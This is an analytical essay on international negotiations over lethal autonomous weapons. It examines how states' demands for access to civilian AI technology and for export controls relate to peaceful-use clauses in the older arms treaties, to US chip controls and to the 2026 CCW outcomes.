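In November 2022, Venezuela's ambassador spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement at the annual meeting of CCW members and repeated its call for a treaty on autonomous weapons (Non-Aligned Movement, 2022). The movement also affirmed every state's right to make, import and export conventional arms for self-defence, and said there should be "no undue restriction" on their transfer. It accused countries that lead in advanced weapons of trying to regulate simpler ones, such as small arms, and rejected "such double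 standards". It argued that the most sophisticated and destructive weapons should be controlled first.

These passages are about guns and other conventional arms, so they are not evidence that the group fears for civilian AI. They do help explain why a bloc that resents restrictions on arms transfers could support a ban on autonomous weapons, which would first restrict the countries with the most advanced arsenals.

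Opponents dispute both parts of this position. The United States holds that the laws of war already provide the framework of prohibitions and restrictions for autonomous weapons, and Britain sees no gap for a treaty to fill. On trade, a supplier can reply that licensing officers have to treat buyers differently because some are more likely to misuse a product. Egypt does not say how to distinguish discrimination from an honest judgement of risk.

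A ban would also need its own trade rules. Pakistan, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, has proposed a protocol that would outlaw the transfer of prohibited weapons as well as their production and use. Egypt could accept that rule without contradicting itself, since it would apply to every buyer. Cameras, processors and software are harder cases because a buyer might or might not put them into a weapon. Published criteria that apply to all countries would meet part of Egypt's objection, but each supplier would still have to judge the buyer.

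### The Philippines and Argentina on export controls

The Philippines wants a binding treaty and sees export controls as a useful addition. It proposed to the United Nations that members of the export-control regimes, and other states with controls on strategic trade, agree on a functional definition of autonomous weapons and narrow down what to control. Their lists might include technologies that precede a finished weapon, such as "military-grade" algorithms that identify targets for offensive weapons. The Philippines is not a member of the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, so other states would largely write the controls it is asking for.

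The Philippines has a reasonable case for export controls. A treaty may take years to negotiate, and some military powers may never join, whereas suppliers could update their control lists much sooner. The Philippines also worries about armed groups obtaining these weapons, and a treaty among governments would not bind such groups directly. Its proposal is fairly narrow. It does not oppose military AI for navigation or precision guidance, and it would exempt defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft.

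The controls would be difficult to apply mainly because they would have to cover software. A licensing officer can probably recognise a finished program for choosing targets, but would find it much harder to classify a general vision program that a city could use to count lorries and an army could later adapt to attack them. Software is also easy to copy, and Sri Lanka says states could acquire the technology relatively easily. New Zealand thinks the weapons will almost certainly spread and eventually reach armed groups. If they are right, licensing may slow the spread but will not prevent it, and it will still delay honest buyers.

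Argentina wants both export controls and access to the technology. It asks states to update their export rules for military and sensitive goods, including intangible technology, to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. It also says that no measure should limit or deny states' right to "access, develop, research, acquire, produce, transfer or use autonomous technologies", and it does not confine that right to peaceful purposes. Taken literally, the second demand would defeat the first, because every export licence limits a transfer.

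A more generous reading is that Argentina wants controls on weapons and free trade in everything else. It says that rules should focus on the weapons and should not reserve the benefits of new technology for more advanced countries. It also wants technology transfer to help poorer states carry out legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon is lawful. Argentina belongs to the Australia Group, and later in 2024 it voted against China's General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses, so speaking of a broad right to technology evidently does not commit it to supporting China's campaign for one.

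The United Nations summary also records a demand that there be "no undue restrictions" on transfers of technology related to autonomous weapons, and contrasts it with the view that the export-control regimes could deal with the risk of proliferation. It attributes neither view to a country. Argentina's submission is the closest to the demand in substance, and the wording resembles what the Non-Aligned Movement had said about arms in 2022. But the report prints some submissions only in shortened form (Australia's is mostly a list of headings), so the phrase may come from a longer version. The demand covers more than civilian access, since technology "related to" these weapons includes military technology.

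### The argument from chemistry and biology

Campaigners for a ban use the older treaties differently. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, released an open letter that thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. The signatories compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom, they wrote, had no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and had broadly supported the treaties against them. They said that most AI researchers likewise did not want to build AI weapons, and feared that others who did so would tarnish the field and provoke a public backlash that could reduce AI's benefits to society.

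China and India say restrictions on weapons could threaten civilian technology, whereas the researchers thought the weapons themselves were the threat and a ban would protect it. New Zealand's remark about AI's social licence follows the same reasoning as the researchers'.

The drafting of the chemical and biological weapons treaties gives the researchers some support, because both use the general purpose criterion. A treaty could treat autonomy in the same way, prohibiting a machine that selects and attacks people without human control but not a fruit-picking robot with similar cameras. Costa Rica's submission advocates both emerging technologies for health care, education and climate action and a complete prohibition on autonomous weapons whose critical functions lack meaningful human control.

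Developing countries could reply, though they seldom do in this debate, that the bans left chemists free to do civilian research, but that this freedom is less useful to a chemist whose country cannot buy a reactor vessel. The researchers' letter was about scientists' attitudes and the reputation of their field, and did not discuss trade. In the campaigners' favour, the Australia Group's controls on chemicals are older than the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the ban did not create them. The history is therefore good evidence that a ban need not stop civilian research, but it gives a country no assurance that suppliers will sell it the equipment.

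The ICRC wants a binding treaty, but it does not mention the chemical and biological bans in the UN-published summary of its views. It takes much of its proposed language from the laws of war and the CCW's rules on mines, including a requirement that some weapons destroy or deactivate themselves once they no longer serve their military purpose. That model suits its proposal, which would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the others.

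### Who cites the treaties and who borrows their language

Governments rarely cite the peaceful-use clauses when they discuss autonomous weapons. China, India, Russia, Egypt, Argentina and the Philippines raise civilian technology or export controls in their 2024 submissions, but none names Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention or Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Non-Aligned Movement does not name them in its two 2022 papers either.

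These governments borrow the language of the peaceful-use clauses. China speaks of a "right" to peaceful use, as the nuclear treaty does, and Argentina's list of verbs closely resembles the one in Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The similarity may be deliberate, or diplomats may be repeating phrases they know from other meetings. The borrowed words have no legal force here, because none of the three clauses gives anyone a right to AI.

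China names the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as its model for banning unacceptable autonomous weapons. The protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. It has no peaceful-use clause, yet surgeons and surveyors still use lasers. This suggests that a narrow ban can leave civilian technology alone without such a clause.

Campaigners paid little attention to the access question when they counted governments' views. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, reviewed 58 submissions from states and intergovernmental groups. Its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation and 35 clearly supported a binding instrument. The summary of China's submission mentions the threat to legitimate defence but omits the right to peaceful use, and the summary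 of Argentina's omits the right to autonomous technologies. Anyone who relied on these summaries would not learn that either government had raised the issue, though the coalition warns that such short entries cannot capture every nuance.

The positions do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries:

| | New treaty | Access to technology | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Open to a ban on "unacceptable" weapons | Claims a right to peaceful use | Not raised |
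| India | Does not call for one | Warns against stigma | Not raised |
| Russia | Sees no grounds for new limits | Wants peaceful robotics protected | Not raised |
| Egypt | Wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Wants help for developing countries | Opposes discriminatory controls |
| Argentina | Co-sponsored a draft protocol | Claims a broad right to autonomous technologies | Wants updated controls |
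| Philippines | Wants one | Accepts some military uses of AI | Wants regimes to consider controls |
| Cuba and Pakistan | Want one | Not raised | Not raised |
| New Zealand | Wants one | Fears a backlash against AI | Not raised |
| United States | Regards existing law as the framework | Not raised | Not raised |

New Zealand is much richer than Pakistan, but both want a treaty. India and the United States also differ greatly in income, and neither calls for one. Egypt and the Philippines, both developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, disagree about export controls. India also belongs to the movement, but its submission gives priority to definitions and does not repeat the movement's call for a binding instrument.

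In its submission on autonomous weapons, Cuba calls for an urgent ban on fully autonomous ones and does not ask for guaranteed access to civilian technology. This is the most surprising case because Cuba, given its complaints about sanctions, has as much reason as any country to fear new restrictions.

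## Whether the precedents fit autonomous weapons

Cuba does not need a promise of access if a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect civilian trade. The expert group's drafts are now detailed enough to check this. They also show how much a clause from the older treaties could help a buyer, and how poorly some of those clauses suit software.

### What the rolling text restricts

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of elements for an instrument, contains one rule on trade in its version of 18 December 2025. States "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war, but they may keep or transfer a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. A country could still sell autonomous weapons that are lawful to use, and the rule does not mention cameras,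 processors or software.

The definition also excludes most civilian products, because it covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. A vision module on a crop-spraying drone, for example, falls outside it since it has no weapon attached.

Two other provisions come closer to covering civilian work. One requires developers to take the prohibitions into account when they design autonomous weapons, which clearly covers an arms laboratory but probably not a researcher who trains a general vision program. The other requires states to take all appropriate steps to prevent violations of the laws of war by people under their jurisdiction. A supplier state could cite that duty as a reason to require export licenses, although it can require them without a treaty.

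The rolling text has no peaceful-use clause. The closest passage encourages states to exchange their practices in legal reviews of new weapons, voluntarily and with regard for national security and commercial secrets. These conditions protect countries that own the technology, but the passage contains no commitments to countries that want to buy it.

### What the September 2026 report changed

The group revised the text again in June 2026 (UNODA, 2026) and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed a paragraph that Austria described as covering manufacturing and other issues. It appears to have been the rule on manufacture and transfer, since Armenia regretted the same morning that the new draft did not deal with transfers. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. According to the transcript (United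 Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He left the matter to future negotiations.

The adopted report probably still omits the rule. In den Bosch later summarised the report for the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, in a session transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed the definition, the laws of war, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not transfers or peaceful use. The report therefore seems to restrict trade even less than the December draft did.

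The new definition is broader, however. It covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", excluded equipment that a weapon could work without. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Read literally, the new wording could cover parts of a sensor network merely because they can contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon.

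In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Even on Sari's reading, a component has to operate together with a weapon, and the duty to review falls on the state that develops or acquires the system, so a farm with an unarmed drone has nothing to review. If the export control regimes took up the Philippines' proposal for a functional definition, export officials might borrow the wording for their control lists. That could do more harm, because almost any good vision program is capable of contributing to an attack.

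Defining autonomous weapons by capability also weakens the comparison with chemical weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on 4 September that the definition does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for, and that the group had considered proposals to define systems that way but had not adopted them. The general purpose criterion in the chemical treaty does depend on purpose. The report's definition is only a description, and negotiators could still write a ban based on purpose or use, but campaigners can no longer assume that the treaty would follow the chemical model.

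Türkiye tried to protect civilian industry with a statement that day. It said that nothing in the report should affect states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require them to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A national statement does not bind the other members. This one would also disappoint many of the countries that invoke peaceful use, because it protects producers from interference and from requests to share technology.

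### Five models for a peaceful-use clause

The group's mandate told it to take account of the CCW's existing protocols, the separate agreements in which the convention sets rules for particular weapons. Two of them offer models alongside the 2019 principle and the biological and chemical treaties:

| Model | What a supplier would have to do |
|---|---|
| 2019 principle, moved into a preamble | Nothing specific |
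| Biological Weapons Convention: no hampering | Carry out the new rules without hampering other members' development |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: limit on trade barriers | Review its trade rules and drop any that conflict with the treaty |
| CCW mines protocol: technology cooperation | Share equipment and information needed to carry out the protocol |
| CCW blinding-lasers protocol: silence | Nothing |

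Lawyers use a treaty's preamble to interpret the articles that follow. If a ban on "developing" autonomous weapons were ambiguous, a preamble line about peaceful uses would favour the reading that does not cover a university robotics course, but it would not help a company whose supplier had refused to ship.

The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members not to hamper development, but only in how they carry out the convention. If negotiators copied this duty into a protocol on autonomous weapons, a supplier state could argue that its licensing decisions rest on an older national security law unrelated to the protocol. To rule out that argument, the clause would have to cover export controls by name.

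The Chemical Weapons Convention does address trade barriers, which makes its clause the most useful of the five to an importer. It protects trade for "purposes not prohibited", which are nearly all civilian because the convention bans chemical weapons outright. But under the two-tier approach that most governments favour, many autonomous weapons would remain lawful. The same words in an autonomous weapons treaty would therefore protect the sale of targeting software for a lawful armed drone, and suppliers would not agree to that. Negotiators would need to write "civilian purposes" instead and accept an argument over whether the term covers police, border guards and rescue services.

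The technology cooperation article in the CCW's mines protocol, as amended in 1996, commits parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for carrying out the protocol and clearing mines. It also bars them from placing "undue restrictions" on mine-clearance equipment for humanitarian purposes, and requires those able to help with clearance to do so. A similar article on autonomous weapons could cover testing tools, devices that deactivate a weapon, and training for legal reviews, which Argentina has requested. Countries could agree on this more easily than on the other binding models, since many CCW members already accept such a duty. But it would only cover compliance with the autonomous weapons protocol, so a country that wanted robots for its ports could not rely on it.

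The lasers protocol works without a peaceful-use clause partly because its ban is so narrow. It covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind, so a surgeon's laser clearly falls outside it. A negotiator who cites this precedent for leaving out the clause should also want a definition based on design. The September report's definition is based on capability, which makes the precedent weaker.

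### How AI differs from uranium and chemicals

The older clauses deal with materials that an inspector can weigh, so an oversized stockpile of phosgene is evidence of its owner's purpose. A company can copy a vision program a thousand times at almost no cost, so the number of copies is not evidence of how the company intends to use it. A lawyer could still define an autonomous weapon by its purpose, but officials would lose one of the main ways of proving that purpose.

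A product's purpose can also change after the sale. A fermenter needs work before it can produce anthrax, whereas a software update can turn a program that counts cattle into one that follows people. An inspection would therefore be a poor guide to how the software is used even a few days later.

Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention give a supplier some independent reason to trust a buyer. The texts written so far on autonomous weapons do not provide for inspections by any agency. Under the rolling text, each government reviews its own weapons and investigates its own incidents. The Biological Weapons Convention is therefore the closest precedent, but an unpromising one for importers, because it too leaves most judgements about purpose to the exporter.

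The bargain also differs, because members of a two-tier instrument would renounce far less than the nuclear treaty requires. They would give up only the autonomous weapons that break the laws of war, which existing law already forbids them to use, so a supplier could fairly ask why it owed an importer anything in exchange. A country that agreed to a total ban on fully autonomous weapons, which Cuba and Egypt want, would have a stronger claim to something in return.

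Software is much easier to obtain than uranium. Researchers publish many vision programs openly, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list exempts software in the public domain. A small company can download such a program and adapt it without asking any government. For much of the software, a right of access would therefore give buyers little that they don't already have. Buyers depend on suppliers mainly for hardware, the best unpublished programs and computing services rented over the internet.

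### Advanced chips and the controls on them

Advanced AI chips resemble nuclear material more than software does. They are physical objects that officials can count, and very few companies can make them. Developers use them in large numbers to train AI systems, so a government that controls their export can slow another country's AI development, civilian and military together.

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its stated reasons included China's use of such computing in autonomous military systems. In 2023 it extended the chip rules to dozens of other countries, partly to stop resale to China. A rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales to most of the world, including most developing countries, and required licences to export the unpublished parameters of the most advanced AI models. The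 Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

In January 2026 the department moved some sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a limit on volume. The department kept the presumption of refusal for faster chips. One government thus changed access to the most important AI hardware several times in four years, and buyers in third countries had no formal part in any of those decisions.

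Washington imposed the chip controls when no treaty on autonomous weapons existed. That is good evidence against the fear that a treaty is what would set off restrictions, and it gives importers reason to doubt that avoiding a treaty will protect their access. A treaty might still give suppliers one more justification for restrictions, much as they now cite their duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention not to help a weapons programme.

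A peaceful-use clause would probably not apply to these controls. The United States would first have to accept the clause, and could then argue that its chip rules protect national security and do not implement the protocol. When China complained about the rules to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

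The chip controls also fit autonomous weapons badly. A drone that recognises vehicles can run on a small, cheap processor far below the American performance thresholds, while a university training a large medical model needs many controlled chips. Limits on powerful chips may slow an army's most ambitious AI projects, but using them to stop simple autonomous drones would burden civilian researchers more than drone makers.

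### A farming company orders a drone vision module

Suppose a farming company in Zambia orders 200 vision modules from a German manufacturer. Each contains a camera, a small processor and software that recognises cattle and keeps a drone above them. With some work, an armed group could use the same module to follow trucks.

The rolling text would not affect the order, because its transfer rule applies only to autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and the module includes no weapon. The September definition leads to the same result. If somebody later mounts the module on an armed drone, it may become part of a weapon system, and the laws of war then apply to whoever uses it. But the text would not help the farm either, since Zambia could not cite anything in it if Germany blocked the shipment.

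If the treaty had a clause modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention and both countries had joined, the farm's purpose would count as lawful. Germany would have had to review its export rules and could not keep barriers that conflicted with the treaty. It could still refuse this order if it had reason to think the modules would end up with the armed group, and it could claim that the refusal served the treaty. The company could not complain, but its government could raise the case at a meeting of the parties. Germany would not have to reverse its decision.

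Licensing law would determine whether the manufacturer could ship the modules. Germany applies the European Union's dual-use regulation, so the manufacturer would first check its control list. An ordinary daylight camera with a small processor is usually not on the list, in which case the order could ship without a licence. Many thermal cameras are listed, though those that run at nine frames a second or fewer are generally not controlled. If the farm wanted a faster thermal camera to find cattle at night, the manufacturer would have to apply for a licence, and officials would ask who would use the modules and whether anyone might divert them.

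Officials can also stop the export of an unlisted product under the regulation's catch-all rules. For conventional military uses, these rules apply mainly when the destination is under an arms embargo. Because Sudan is under an embargo and Zambia is not, a Sudanese farm that ordered the same daylight module could face questions that the Zambian farm would avoid. American re-export rules might also apply if the module contained enough controlled US parts.

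The thermal camera therefore matters more to this order than anything in the Geneva texts. A CWC-style clause might make a German official more careful about refusing, but the farm would gain more from a duty on suppliers to decide within a fixed time and explain what assurances would change a refusal. None of the five models contains such a duty.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Before the final session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. At the conference, around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. The United States, Russia and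 Israel opposed them.

The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise. The legal news service Jurist reports that the 128 members gave the expert group a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the group finishes drafting. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

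The undecided legal form complicates any proposal on peaceful use. In a non-binding framework, even the strictest limit on trade barriers would be a political promise, little stronger than the 2019 principle, so suppliers might accept generous language. If members then turned the text into a protocol, the same suppliers would want to weaken it. A government that cares about access should therefore decide early what its clause would mean in either form.

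The expert group is the obvious place to propose a peaceful-use clause. In den Bosch said that the deleted paragraph might become part of future negotiations, and a rule on transfers would give importers an opening to ask for matching protection for civilian trade. Consensus gives them some leverage, since China or Argentina could withhold agreement from a text that lacks the clause, but suppliers could also block a text that includes it.

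Article 8 of the CCW offers another route, because it lets any member propose an additional protocol and requires the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference if a majority of members agree. The 66 members in the campaigners' August count would be just enough if all of them supported a conference, but they have not said they would. Members have so far adopted every CCW protocol by consensus, so a majority could probably start negotiations but not finish them alone.

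States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and adopt a clause by vote, but the clause would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, which controls many of the chips, stayed out of both treaties. A right of access would be worth little to an importer if the main suppliers had not accepted it.
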